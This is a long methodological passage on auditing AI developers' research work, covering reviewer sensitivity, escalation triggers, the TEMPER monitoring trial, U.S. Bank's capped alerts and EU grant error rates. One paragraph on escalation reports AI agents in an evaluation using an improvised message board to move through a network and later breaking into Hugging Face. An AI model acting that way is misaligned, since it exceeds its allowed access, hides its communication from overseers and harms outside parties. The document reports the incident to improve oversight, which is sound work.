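Human reviewers overlap less than AI reviewers in the issues they raise. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, found an overlap of 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers and 21.0% for pairs of AI reviewers.

Still, finding 93 errors instead of 71 is a large improvement, and it came from combining different systems. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. An office that wants a second AI opinion should get it from a different developer's model. It should also give the screener a list of what each case must contain, such as the number of runs the team discarded, because a missing item is easier to notice with a list.

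#### Too many comments

Litvak's best system made 512 comments on ten papers. If any comment counted as a flag, all ten papers would go to a deep audit. Litvak didn't check how many of the comments were justified, but even correct comments are often minor. In *To Err Is Human*, people confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes that the AI checker reported in 60 published papers, but considered only 86 of the 263 substantive.

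Zubeldia and colleagues tested for false alarms using copies without planted errors and found rates below 10% for most systems. But they judged each objection separately, and an audit office needs the rate per case. If 5% of objections are false, a review with 20 independent objections has a 64% chance of containing at least one false one. The office should count only objections that, if correct, would change the result or the decision based on it, and then measure how often sound cases draw such an objection.

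### Measuring sensitivity in a running programme

An office needs to know how good its own reviewers are at catching defects, because the number of reviews it needs depends on their sensitivity. Results from journals and clinical trials can't show this, but the office can measure it by planting defects or repeating some reviews.

To plant a defect, someone outside the review team copies a sound case and changes one thing in the copy, such as altering a score in the summary so that it no longer matches the raw results. The copy then goes into the normal queue. To keep the defect harmless, the person who plants it must leave the original case unchanged and withdraw the copy after the review so that nobody relies on it. If reviewers are supposed to look at raw data, the office has to copy that data too, or they will notice that the case isn't real.

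The planted defects shouldn't be too easy to find. The AI systems caught Litvak's first set so readily that he had to make harder ones, partly by deleting text. Zubeldia and colleagues used three levels of severity and put only a few errors in each copy, since a real paper rarely has a dozen. An office could do the same and include some unaltered cases to measure false alarms. Reviewers may be more alert if they know defects have been planted, but in the experiment by Godlee et al., a group that didn't know it was in a study performed about the same as the others.

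Estimating the catch rate precisely takes many planted defects. If reviewers catch 24 of 30, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%. An AI screener is easier to test because it can read hundreds of altered copies in a day. Litvak notes that some providers update a model without changing its name, so the office should repeat the test regularly.

Planted defects test a review only on the kinds of problem someone thought to plant. To test it on real problems, a second team can review a random subset of cases without seeing the first team's conclusions. The subset must include cases that the first team or the AI screener cleared, because those cases contain the missed problems. The FDA centres that overruled their inspectors had read the inspectors' reports first, so their reviews were not blind repeats.

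Suppose both teams review the same 100 cases. After someone has weeded out the false alarms, the first team has found 12 problem cases and the second team ten, with eight in common. The first team caught eight of the second team's ten, so its sensitivity is about 80%. Ecologists count animals with the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, and it also gives an estimate of the total:

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15$$

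The teams found 14 different problem cases between them, so they probably both missed about one.

This calculation assumes that the teams miss problems independently. If another ten cases have a flaw that isn't on either team's checklist, the true total is 25 and the first team's sensitivity is 48%, but the estimate is still 80%. The second team is less likely to miss the same problems if it has different training, or if it works from raw data when the first team relied on documents.

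How often the two teams agree is a poor measure of what a short review misses. If 5% of cases have a problem, a reviewer who passes everything without looking agrees with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time. The second team can also be wrong when the two disagree. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a comparison in which an AI agent and a human audit each checked 340 statistical claims. They agreed on 86%, and a third check that settled the rest found that both had made errors.

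## When to escalate, and how many deep audits follow

After a focused review, someone has to decide whether the findings justify a deep audit, which takes much longer. In the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI developers, auditors would spend about 1,000 hours on 22 audits, or roughly 45 hours each, enough time for eleven four-hour reviews. An office that escalates too readily has little time left to review anything else, but it still has to escalate often enough to follow up on what its reviews find.

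### What can trigger a deep audit

A single critical finding is the easiest trigger to apply, and the National Cancer Institute's research groups use it for re-audits. At an AI developer, an equivalent might be finding a model's test questions in its training data. The office needs a written list of what counts as critical, because otherwise reviewers will escalate inconsistently.

Lesser findings can also trigger escalation if there are enough of them. At SWOG, an "excessive number" is enough for a re-audit, and the auditors decide what is excessive. TEMPER, a study of hospital visits described below, instead set thresholds in advance for some kinds of finding. Of its 34 critical findings, 20 were accumulations of major ones. Nine of those 20 came from sites that had been slow to get patients to sign updated consent forms, so a count can escalate a case over repeated paperwork delays. The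 count should also allow for the size of the case, since five errors in 20 records are a worse sign than five in 400.

Refusal or delay can also be a trigger, as it is at Temple. Bodkin and colleagues give a team a fixed period in which to meet the auditors. If they don't meet in time, the auditors record "Unable to Assess" and the work goes on hold, with the same restrictions as after a failed audit, until the team meets them. This seems a good compromise. Delay often has an innocent cause, such as a key person being on leave, so the rule doesn't treat it as proof of a problem, but it also ensures that a team gains nothing by stalling.

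A complaint or an incident can send a case straight to a deep audit, without a focused review. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest unscheduled reviews after events such as a safety incident, a gap in the monitoring logs, or a release that went ahead without the required safety approval. These triggers reach cases that the random draw would probably have missed. Gomez and colleagues expect such a rapid review to take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance. That is far too slow for deciding whether to stop a system that is misbehaving now, so someone needs the authority to pause the work before the audit.

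Finally, a reviewer may escalate a case because something seems wrong, even though no written rule applies. Reviewers who use their judgement can catch problems that the rules miss, but they can also dismiss a real warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, 2026. Staff traced it to AI agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

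One bad call shows how much can depend on whoever is on duty, though the same staff may have dismissed many other alerts correctly. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and that work will pause automatically if the issue isn't resolved. In June, work continued if staff did nothing. An audit office could adopt a similar safeguard by letting reviewers escalate on judgement alone, but requiring a second person's signature before anyone overrides a written trigger.

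### Missed problems and false alarms

An office that escalates every case with even one unexplained discrepancy will send most of the flawed cases it reviews to a deep audit, along with many sound ones where somebody just forgot to write down a reason. If it waits for three discrepancies, it will waste fewer deep audits but miss more flawed cases. With the same checks and reviewers, it can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, so it needs better checks to reduce both.

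When problems are rare, most flags are false even if the reviewers are fairly good. If a share $p$ of cases are flawed, the sensitivity is $s$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

The numerator is the share of reviewed cases that are flawed and flagged, and the denominator adds the share that are sound but flagged by mistake. The table uses an assumed sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

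| Failure rate | Correct flags per 100 reviews | False flags per 100 reviews | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| 5% | 3 | 9.5 | 24% |
| 2% | 1.2 | 9.8 | 11% |
| 0.5% | 0.3 | 9.95 | 3% |

Flaws become 40 times rarer between the first row and the last, but the number of flags falls only by about half, from 20 to just over ten. An office with few flawed cases can't expect few deep audits, because its workload depends mainly on how often reviewers flag sound cases. At a failure rate of 2%, cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 5% would reduce the number of deep audits from 11 to about six without losing any correct flags.

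A flag is useful even when it is probably wrong. In the 2% row, a flagged case is more than five times as likely to be flawed as a case picked at random. But the team behind it has very likely done nothing wrong, so the office should present the deep audit as a check rather than an accusation. A case the reviewer clears still has a 0.9% chance of being flawed, less than half the original 2%.

### TEMPER: testing triggers on real sites

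All of this assumes the office knows how well its triggers separate flawed cases from sound ones. In clinical trials, many academic units rank hospitals by warning signs in the data the hospitals submit, and visit the ones that look worst. In *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, Stenning and colleagues (2018) report TEMPER, which they believe was the first study to evaluate this practice specifically.

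The study used three large cancer trials run by a unit at University College London, each with more than 100 sites. Each trial had 10 to 17 triggers. For example, a trigger might fire if a site had returned fewer than 80% of the expected forms and more than 20 were outstanding, if more than 5% of its data items were missing or in doubt, or if it reported unusually many or few serious side effects. Staff could also add a "general concern", perhaps after a worrying phone call. Every three to six months, or more often if necessary, the trial teams looked at each site's total and chose which sites to visit.

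For every site chosen this way, software proposed a partner from the same trial with a similar number of patients and a similar start date, but as few triggers as possible. The chosen sites averaged four triggers and their partners 0.8. Monitors visited both, usually within four weeks of each other, and planned the same checks at each. Site staff didn't know about the study. A committee then reviewed every major and critical finding without knowing whether it came from a chosen site or a partner.

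Stenning and colleagues studied 42 pairs of sites, each made up of one triggered and one untriggered site. They counted only findings that the trial office hadn't already known about, and expected at least one major or critical finding at about 70% of triggered sites and 40% of untriggered sites.

| Sites with at least one new finding | Triggered | Untriggered | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
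|---|---|---|---|
| Major or critical | 88.1% | 81.0% | 7.1 (−8.3 to 22.5) |
| Major or critical, leaving out re-consent | 85.7% | 59.5% | 26.2 (8.0 to 44.4) |
| Major or critical, leaving out all consent findings | 69.0% | 45.2% | 23.8 (3.3 to 44.4) |
| Critical | 36% | 19% | 17 (−2 to 35) |

On the main measure, in the first row, the triggers were almost useless because serious findings were so common that a visit to nearly any site would have produced one. More than half of the major findings concerned re-consent, which requires a site to ask patients to sign again after the trial's information is updated. The committee had recommended a second analysis without these findings, because the updates typically covered minor changes in side effects that a site could have explained without a new signature. In that analysis, the triggered sites were clearly worse.

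The committee made this recommendation before the first analysis, so Stenning and colleagues didn't simply search for a version that worked. Even so, they concluded that the triggers, as used in these trials, didn't discriminate well enough. The difference in critical findings was large but could have been due to chance.

#### Triggers that nobody has tested

The trials had adopted their triggers without testing them first, and many turned out to be weak. Only three (slow answers to data queries, departures from the trial's plan, and general concern) had even a modest association with serious findings, and Stenning and colleagues didn't adjust for testing many triggers. High enrolment and poor return of forms, both common triggers, had no clear value. There was also no evidence that sites with more active trials per staff member did worse, although Northeastern treats a heavy workload as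 a sign of risk. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more for a single trigger, so it may have missed smaller effects.

A plausible trigger can therefore fail. The signs of risk proposed for AI developers are as untested as the TEMPER triggers were before the study. An office can use them to decide where to look first, but it has no basis yet for assuming that a case without them is sound. In TEMPER, 25 of the 42 untriggered sites had a major or critical finding, even excluding findings about re-consent.

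An office could copy the TEMPER design by pairing each escalated case with a similar one that had no triggers, auditing both in the same way, and asking someone who doesn't know which is which to grade the findings. With 42 extra deep audits at 45 hours each, this would take 1,890 hours. A quicker first step is to look at which faults keep turning up in escalated cases. Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, went through the 312 major and critical findings from all the TEMPER visits and asked trial staff which remedies were practical. They concluded that 306 could in theory be prevented or found without a visit. Keeping a log at each site of which patients had signed the updated forms would alone address 163 of them. Cragg and colleagues call this a best case and warn that the central checks would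 take money and staff time, but an office that keeps escalating cases for the same fault should probably fix the cause of that fault.

Other research is more encouraging about reducing routine visits. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised comparison of the two approaches, and its title states the result. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, cites evidence that central statistical monitoring, which looks for problems in the pooled data, improves several measures of data quality. These results support spending less time at sites, but they don't show that any particular untested trigger works.

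### A budget for two tiers

All figures in this example are assumed. An AI developer has 2,000 cases in a quarter, and 40 of them (2%) have a serious flaw. Its auditors draw 100 cases at random and spend 4 hours on a focused review of each. The review flags 60% of the cases that have a serious flaw and 10% of those that don't. Every flagged case gets a 45-hour deep audit, which confirms the flaw in 80% of the flawed cases it examines and never confirms a flaw that isn't there.

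The 100 cases include two flawed ones on average. Reviewers flag 1.2 of the two, along with 9.8 of the 98 sound cases, so 11 cases go to a deep audit. The total time is

$$100 \times 4 + 11 \times 45 = 895 \text{ hours}$$

Of the 1.2 flawed cases that reach a deep audit, the auditors confirm 80%, or 0.96. The office has spent almost 900 hours to confirm about one of the 40 flaws. Of the rest, 38 are never drawn for review, 0.8 get past the focused review and only 0.24 get past the deep audit, so a better deep audit would hardly change the result.

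To find the chance of confirming at least one flaw, the detection formula has to include both sensitivities:

$$1 - (1 - 0.02 \times 0.6 \times 0.8)^{100} \approx 62\%$$

Now suppose the auditors choose cases by signs of risk, which triples the flaw rate among the cases they review from 2% to 6%.

| | Random selection | Risk-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed cases among the 100 reviewed | 2 | 6 |
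| Correct flags | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| False flags | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Deep audits | 11 | 13 |
| Total hours | 895 | 985 |
| Flaws confirmed | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Chance of confirming at least one | 62% | 95% |

With 10% more hours, the office confirms three times as many flaws. But the 95% chance depends on the signs of risk being that good. If flaws were only twice as common where those signs appear, roughly the difference in critical findings between the two groups in TEMPER, the chance would be 86%. If the signs didn't predict flaws at all, it would fall back to 62%, and the office would also lose its estimate of how common flaws are.

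#### How strict the trigger should be

The office could also change the trigger for deep audits without changing its total hours. In the next table, it always selects at random and spends 895 hours. The sensitivities and false-positive rates are again assumed.

| Trigger | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Focused reviews | Deep audits | Flaws confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 25% | 57 | 15 | 0.7 |
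| Medium | 60% | 10% | 100 | 11 | 0.96 |
| Strict | 40% | 3% | 157 | 6 | 1.0 |

The loose trigger does worst, even though it misses the fewest flawed cases among those reviewed, because the office spends three quarters of its time on deep audits that mostly find nothing. The strict trigger does about as well as the medium one, but only if the office uses the hours it saves to do 57 more reviews. If the office switched from the medium trigger to the strict one and still reviewed 100 cases, it would save about 330 hours and confirm 0.64 flaws on average, a third fewer than before.

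A strict trigger is also wrong for cases where a single miss would be disastrous. If the office reviews every release decision anyway, it has no other cases to spend the saved hours on, and at a sensitivity of 40%, six in ten flawed releases pass. A low threshold makes sense for releases, and a higher one for routine experiments.

### When flags exceed capacity

Eleven deep audits a quarter is an average. With the assumed figures for random selection, there is a 42% chance of 12 or more flags in any quarter, which would leave an office that budgets for exactly 11 deep audits short. Complaints and incidents add more deep audits to the total.

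Suppose the office has only 360 hours a quarter for deep audits, enough for eight. If it queues the flagged cases it can't audit, the queue grows by an average of three cases a quarter. After a year, 12 cases are waiting, or four and a half months of work, and the company may already have released a model that depends on one of them. If the office instead picks eight flagged cases at random each quarter and drops the others, its chance of confirming at least one flaw falls from 62% to about 50%.

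The auditors could also try to audit all 11 cases in the same 360 hours, spending about 33 hours on each. This beats doing eight full audits only if the shorter audit still has a sensitivity above 58%. That calculation leaves out the risk that a case that passes a hurried deep audit will be filed as sound and probably never looked at again, whereas a flag that nobody has followed up stays visibly open.

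The last option is to raise the threshold until there are few enough flags for the staff to investigate. U.S. Bank did this for years in its checks for money laundering. Software screened transactions as the first tier, and a staff of about 30 investigated its alerts as the second. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a notice from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, describes how the bank capped alerts from the six searches that produced the most. An employee noted that the number of alerts investigated was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

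The bank had a good way of checking its caps, called below-threshold testing. Investigators examined a sample of alerts just below the cut-off, which they would normally have ignored. In November 2011, staff concluded that about half of the alerts sampled over the past year had led to a report of suspicious activity to the authorities. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds and investigate more alerts. Instead, the bank stopped the tests in April 2012. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found that the software had produced alerts on more than 57,000 customers, possibly including some duplicates, and that the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

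Bank officials also hid the caps from their regulator, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. When the bank later rechecked six months of transactions, it got 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports, about one for every 11 alerts, which is similar to the proportion of correct flags in the invented office. Most of the suppressed alerts were probably false alarms, but suppressing them hid more than 2,000 transactions or patterns that the bank should have reported. Its parent company agreed to pay $528 million, and the bank another $70 million to FinCEN.

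An audit office with few reviewers could drift into the same practice without anyone intending to deceive. A reviewer who knows the deep auditors are busy until March may decide that a borderline case is fine. No rule has changed, so nobody records a decision, and the falling number of flags looks like an improvement in the work.

### Protecting the second tier

An office can reserve hours for deep audits and not let routine reviews or release deadlines use them up. In the random-selection example, 675 hours would cover 15 deep audits, and the chance of more than 15 flags in a quarter would be only 8%. In most quarters some time would be left over, and the auditors could use it to deep-audit a few cases that the focused review had cleared, including some just below the threshold. Those audits would give them the information that U.S. Bank stopped collecting.

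In quarters when even this isn't enough, the office can call on outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues point out that this lets a company with its own audit staff carry out occasional deep investigations without permanently hiring more people. The specialists would need access to sensitive systems and someone to coordinate them, so it is better to settle contracts and security checks before there is a backlog. More auditors also mean more interviews and document requests, and Gomez and colleagues warn that these can divert the audited teams from their own safety and engineering work.

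A brief second check can also reduce the deep-audit workload. Suppose an auditor spends three hours on each of the 11 flags, asking the team for the missing file or an explanation, and this clears half of the false flags but also wrongly clears a tenth of the correct ones. About six cases would remain for a deep audit. The office would save about 190 hours but confirm 0.86 flaws instead of 0.96. The office should skip this check when a flag came from suspected deliberate deception, because the questions would warn the team.

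The office should write down the threshold before the quarter begins and share it with at least the company's board and any outside body that relies on the audits. It may have good reason to change the threshold later, such as evidence that a trigger is worthless, but it should record the date and reason and get approval from someone who isn't responsible for the audit budget. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether flags fell from 11 to six because the research improved or because the trigger became harder to set off.

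The office should also count the flags it didn't pursue. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to write a short *screening report*, with their evidence and reasons, when they look into a piece of work and decide not to audit it. Auditors can't use a screening report to fail anyone or demand changes. The periodic reports to leadership, and if possible to the public, would include the share of cases that ended this way and the median and 95th-percentile wait between requesting an audit and holding the meeting. A review board would compare the number of audits with the number the budget allowed. These figures would reveal a queue or a quietly raised threshold fairly early, if reviewers record each flag before anyone asks whether there is time to follow it up.

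If the office pursues the eight most alarming of 11 flags, it will probably confirm more flaws than if it chose eight at random, but it can't assume that the other three contain flaws at the same rate. If it needs an estimate for the whole company, it should pursue every flag from the random sample before those from risk-based reviews, except where a delay could cause harm. A report of one confirmed flaw in eight deep audits should also mention the three flags the office didn't pursue, since with these figures there is about a 29% chance that at least one of three randomly chosen flags is correct.

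## Running the deep audit and acting on its findings

A flag from a focused review means only that something looks wrong. The deep audit has to establish what happened, why, and where else it may have happened. Suppose a team said the training recipe had raised a model's test score from 62% to 67%, but the reviewer rescored the model's stored answers, got 64%, and sent the case to a deep audit.

### From the question to the report

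Before opening more files, the auditors write down what they want to know: whether the recipe helps at all, what made the reported figure wrong, and which other results have the same fault. They also record what would count as a failure, because it's tempting to relax a standard after seeing the evidence. The EU's pandemic recovery fund, for example, pays member states for reaching agreed targets. According to The Brussels Times' *The devil in the details*, the EU's outside auditors found payment requests in 2025 with targets that had been changed without explanation. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let auditors adjust their scope as issues emerge, which is sensible, but they should date each change and still answer the original question.

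Next, someone outside the team copies the stored answers, the code and its history, the computing cluster's job log, and the messages about the result, and switches off any automatic deletion. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents, lets the auditors show later that nobody has edited the copies. If the auditors suspect deception, they should have the copies made before telling the team about the audit.

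The auditors then need more access than the reviewer had. The job log can show whether the team ran the test eight times and kept the best score, and the code history shows who changed the scoring script and when. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that only some of the auditors see the most sensitive material, on site and under a nondisclosure agreement. Gomez and colleagues list another option, access that ends after a set time. With about 45 hours for the whole audit, it makes sense to request more material as the evidence requires it rather than everything at the start.

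The auditors build a timeline from records made at the time, then repeat the work, changing one thing at a time. They get a score of 64% with both their own program and the team's script from before March. The current script gives 67% because since March it has counted blank answers as correct. The old model's 62% came from the earlier script, so the recipe raised the score by two points, not five. On a test with 1,000 questions, a two-point difference could easily be chance.

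Interviews are more useful once the auditors know what the records contain. The auditors speak to people separately and start with open questions, such as how the team normally scores a run, because the answer may show whether the faulty step was a habit. The engineer who edited the script says she wanted to stop it from crashing on blank answers, and her messages from March support this. Without the messages, the auditors could report only that they had found no sign of intent.

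The team then gets the factual part of the draft and a fixed time to request changes. It may know something the auditors missed, such as a correction it has already sent to colleagues. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving companies this chance without letting them influence the conclusions, so the auditors should list each change the team requested and why they accepted or refused it.

The final report should separate what happened, what caused it, how far it spread and what the auditors couldn't determine. The board gets the full version, and outsiders can get one without the confidential details.

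### Isolated or systematic

A focused review can show that a number is wrong, but it rarely shows whether other numbers are wrong for the same reason. Under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, the most common errors were in staff costs, such as missing or unreliable time records and wrong daily rates, according to the European Commission's *Annual Management and Performance Report for the EU Budget* (2026). A researcher who forgets one month's time sheet may affect only one grant, while a finance office that calculates daily rates with the wrong formula probably affects every grant it handles.

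To tell the two apart, the auditors have to name a cause, work out where else it would have produced the fault, and look there. They should also look where it would not have. If the March edit caused the fault, results scored after it should be wrong and earlier ones right. If some of the earlier results are wrong too, the auditors have named the wrong cause or there is a second one.

A team will usually prefer to call its fault isolated, and an auditor with other audits waiting has a reason to agree. Under AUASB's sampling standard, company auditors may treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, and only with a high degree of certainty that it doesn't represent the other items. Research auditors could reasonably adopt the same rule, because people often call a fault isolated when nobody has checked for it elsewhere.

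### Looking back at earlier work

Once the auditors know the cause, they can do a *look-back*, which is a check of earlier work that the cause may have affected. Suppose 60 contributions have used the faulty script since March. Rescoring takes minutes, so the auditors rescore all 60 and find nine whose results change enough to matter. The company can then correct those nine, most of which the random sample would probably have missed.

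The cause also determines whose work to check. If a script was faulty, auditors should check everything scored with it, whichever team did the work, and if someone invented data, they should check everything that person produced. If reviewers had already passed some of the nine contributions, the checklist also needs changing. The National Cancer Institute's re-audits mostly cover new participants, so they do little of this follow-up.

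Some look-backs take too many resources to complete, for example when each check requires retraining a model. The auditors can then start with the work that the most other work depends on and the work closest to the original fault. They need a better stopping rule than "three clean cases in a row", because so few clean cases are weak evidence that the rest is sound.

The nine faulty contributions are 15% of the 60, but this isn't an estimate for the whole company, because the auditors chose those 60 for having used the script.

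### Extrapolating from a random sample

If auditors can't find a common cause, or have no list of the cases it affected, they can still estimate the damage among unsampled cases by *extrapolation*, which means applying a sample's error rate to the rest of the frame.

Suppose a research funder has paid 400 claims of €100,000 each. Auditors draw 40 at random and find 34 correct. The other six are overstated by €5,000, €10,000, €15,000, €20,000, €30,000 and €40,000. That makes €120,000, or an average of €3,000 across all 40 claims. The estimated error rate is therefore 3% of the money paid, or €1.2 million across all 400 claims.

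A confidence interval for the average error $\bar{e}$ is

$$\bar{e} \pm t \, \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{1 - \frac{n}{N}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the 40 errors, including the zeros (about €8,610), $n$ is 40, $N$ is 400, and $t$ is about 2.02 for 95% confidence. The last square root adjusts for the auditors having already checked a tenth of the claims. The result is €3,000 ± €2,610 per claim, or between 0.4% and 5.6% of the money. For all 400 claims, that is between about €160,000 and €2.2 million. The interval is rough because a few large errors dominate it.

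A funder that tolerates an error rate of 2% can't tell from this sample whether it has a problem. The auditors would need to check about 170 of the 400 claims to reduce the margin of error to one percentage point. The sample is even less suitable for deciding how much to demand back. In its audits of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, the HHS Office of Inspector General usually recommends recovering the lower limit of a 90% interval, so that the uncertainty favours the audited party. In this example, that would be about €330,000 instead of €1.2 million.

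All of this depends on drawing the sample at random. Suppose 100 of the 400 claims came from first-time recipients, who overclaimed by 8% on average, and the other 300 were too high by 1.33%, so the overall error is still 3%. If the auditors had checked only newcomers because they looked risky, they would have found an error of about 8% and extrapolated it to €3.2 million across all 400 claims. A confidence interval would not reveal the mistake, because it measures chance variation in sampling and not bias in how the cases were chosen. Even if the auditors checked all 100 newcomers and knew their error rate exactly, the estimate for the 400 claims would still be €2 million too high.

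### Changing the inspection rate

A finding can also change how closely auditors look at future work. Factory inspectors have formal rules for this in ISO 2859-1, an international standard for accepting or rejecting batches of goods. In its 1999 edition, inspection starts at a normal level and changes with the supplier's record:

| Change | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two rejected batches within five or fewer in a row |
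| Tightened to normal | Five accepted batches in a row |
| Normal to reduced | A long run of good batches (at least 10 or 15, depending on the plan), steady production, and the approval of whoever is responsible |
| Reduced to normal | One rejected batch, or irregular production |
| Tightened to no inspection | Five batches rejected under tightened inspection; the supplier has to improve before inspection resumes |

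Tightened inspection usually keeps the same sample size but allows fewer defects. In one of the standard's plans, an inspector checks 80 pieces and accepts the batch if there are at most three defects, or at most two under tightened inspection. Tightening the limit lowers the chance of passing a batch with 5% defective pieces from 43% to 23%. But it also rejects more batches from good suppliers. With 1.5% defective, the level this plan is meant to tolerate, the chance of rejection rises from about 3% to 12%. Reduced inspection cuts the sample to 32 pieces.

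If an audit office treated each quarter's reviews of a team as a batch, the team would need at least two and a half years of good results to qualify for reduced inspection. By then, its people and tools might have changed. An office that audits fast-changing work should therefore tighten inspection quickly and relax it slowly. It should also return a team to normal inspection when the team changes its methods, as the standard requires when production becomes irregular. The office also needs to track the people and the code, so that a team can't clear its record by reorganising under a new name.

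Switching rules only affect future work, so an office that tightens inspection after a bad finding still has to do the look-back.

### How the EU audits research grants

Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020, had funded 19,500 grants with almost €53 billion of EU money by the end of 2025. The European Commission, which runs the programme, audits some recipients after paying them. It uses a representative sample to estimate the programme's error rate, and a separate risk-based sample to find and recover money where errors seem likely.

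#### From one grant to the others

When the Commission's auditors found a systematic error under Horizon 2020, they could extend the finding to the recipient's other grants. The Commission sent the recipient a list of the grants it thought were affected. The recipient had 90 days to object, submit corrected accounts or propose another method of correction. If the recipient did not correct the accounts, the Commission could apply a flat percentage correction instead.

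Correcting the same error in other grants can matter far more than the original audit. Suppose auditors check one grant of €300,000 at a university and find that a wrong daily rate inflated the claim by 2.8%, or €8,400. If the university used the same formula for other grants worth €6 million, the correction there is €168,000. Because the auditors know the cause, they can check which grants it affected and don't need a random sample.

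The Commission's research departments have used the following formula to estimate the error that remains after corrections:

$$\text{residual error rate} = \frac{r(P - A) - r_s E}{P}$$

$P$ is all the money claimed, $A$ is the part that auditors checked, and $E$ is the unchecked money claimed by the recipients they audited. The error rate in the representative sample is $r$, and $r_s$ is the part of it that comes from systematic errors. With invented figures of €1,000 million claimed, €100 million checked, €200 million in $E$, an error rate of 3% and a systematic part of 1.2%, the result is

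$$\frac{0.03 \times 900 - 0.012 \times 200}{1{,}000} = 2.46\%$$

Correcting the checked claims lowers the error rate by 0.3 percentage points. Extending the corrections for systematic errors to unchecked claims lowers it by another 0.24 points without auditors opening another file. But the formula assumes that recipients make every correction. If they made only half of the corrections to unchecked claims, the remaining error rate would be 2.58%.

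#### The latest results

For 2024, the Commission had too few Horizon Europe payments to estimate an error rate, so it assumed a flat 2%. It called this conservative, but its tolerance is also 2%, so the assumed rate could not exceed it. For 2025, the error rate after corrections was above 2%, and all eight departments that run Horizon Europe grants and were above a minimum size issued a *reservation*, a formal warning attached to their annual declaration. Two departments also issued reservations for the Digital Europe programme. Few audits of that programme were available, so they used the error rate from Horizon Europe, which has similar rules and some of the same recipients. Only audits of Digital Europe itself can test whether that rate applies.

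The European Court of Auditors, which is independent of the Commission, draws its own random sample. In its audit of 2024, it examined 99 research projects and found measurable errors in 26 of them, according to Ufuk Avrupa (2025), a Turkish site about Horizon Europe. If every project had the same chance of selection, the 95% confidence interval for the share of projects with errors would be about 18% to 36%. The share of money in error can be much lower. In the example of the 400 claims, 15% of the sampled claims had errors, but only 3% of the money was wrong.

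Horizon Europe has simpler rules for reporting costs, but the Court found no significant difference in the share of faulty projects between the 34 it sampled from the new programme and the 65 from the old one. With samples this small, the difference would have to be about 18 percentage points to be significant. The simpler rules could therefore have cut the share from 30% to 18% without the Court being able to confirm it.

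*Cercetarea UE, sub lupa auditorilor*, an article in the Romanian business magazine Capital, reports that the Court reached the same conclusion in its 2025 audit of 12 EU research partnerships. The Court again found wrong staff rates and ineligible costs, and called for better risk analysis to stop errors from recurring. One partnership, on global health, had errors in most of the transactions the Court examined. Errors that recur under a new programme and new rules are probably systematic.

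#### What the Court has criticised

In its report on 2018, the Court objected to how the Commission calculated the error rate for Horizon 2020. Commission auditors rarely checked every cost in a claim, but they divided the errors they found by all the costs in it. If they checked €60,000 of a €100,000 claim and found €3,000 of errors, they would report 3%, although 5% of what they had checked was wrong. The Commission extrapolated systematic errors to the unchecked costs, but not other errors, so the rate was still too low.

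The Court continues to treat the Commission's estimates as minimum figures. The Brussels Times reports that the Court's own estimate of the error rate for EU spending as a whole rose from 3.6% in 2024 to 3.8% in 2025. The Court gave this spending an adverse opinion for the seventh year in a row. In regional and social funding, the Commission's estimate of 2.9% for 2024 was below the Court's range of 3.3% to 8.1%. They disagree partly about what counts as an error, and the Commission argues that some breaches the Court counts give it no legal grounds to recover money. The Court also changed how it quantifies procurement errors, which slightly lowered its estimate for 2025.

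The Commission wants to remove many of these errors by paying *lump sums*, fixed amounts for agreed work, instead of reimbursing costs. It aims to award at least half of the budget for new calls this way in Horizon Europe's main 2026–2027 work programme, but doesn't expect an effect on the error rate before 2029. Fixing the cause of a common error is better than finding it again every year. But a lower rate in 2029 won't prove that recipients have become more careful, because under lump sums auditors will have to check whether the work was done and the fixed price was reasonable, instead of checking costs.

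### Corrections, suspensions and reluctant reviewers

A confirmed fault should at least lead to a correction. The Brussels Times' *Auditors flag 3.8% spending errors as EU budget delivers science, recovery reforms* reports that the European Commission and member states took preventive and corrective measures worth €9 billion in 2025, including interrupted payments and recovered money. Such totals are a poor measure of how strict auditors are. More than €6.5 billion of the total was corrections that member states reported as old regional and social programmes closed. In the part of the budget that includes research, preventive measures fell from €244.7 million to €103.3 million, mainly because the Commission's new accounting system includes only those above €500,000.

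Work may also have to stop, either through a temporary hold that prevents harm while auditors find out what happened, or through a suspension that punishes someone for what the audit found. A hold can be justified on weak evidence if the possible harm is serious, and it shouldn't count against the team. A suspension needs a finished audit and should depend on the cause of the problem. As the Commission said in response to the Court of Auditors' estimated error rate for 2025, an error "does not automatically mean fraud or waste".

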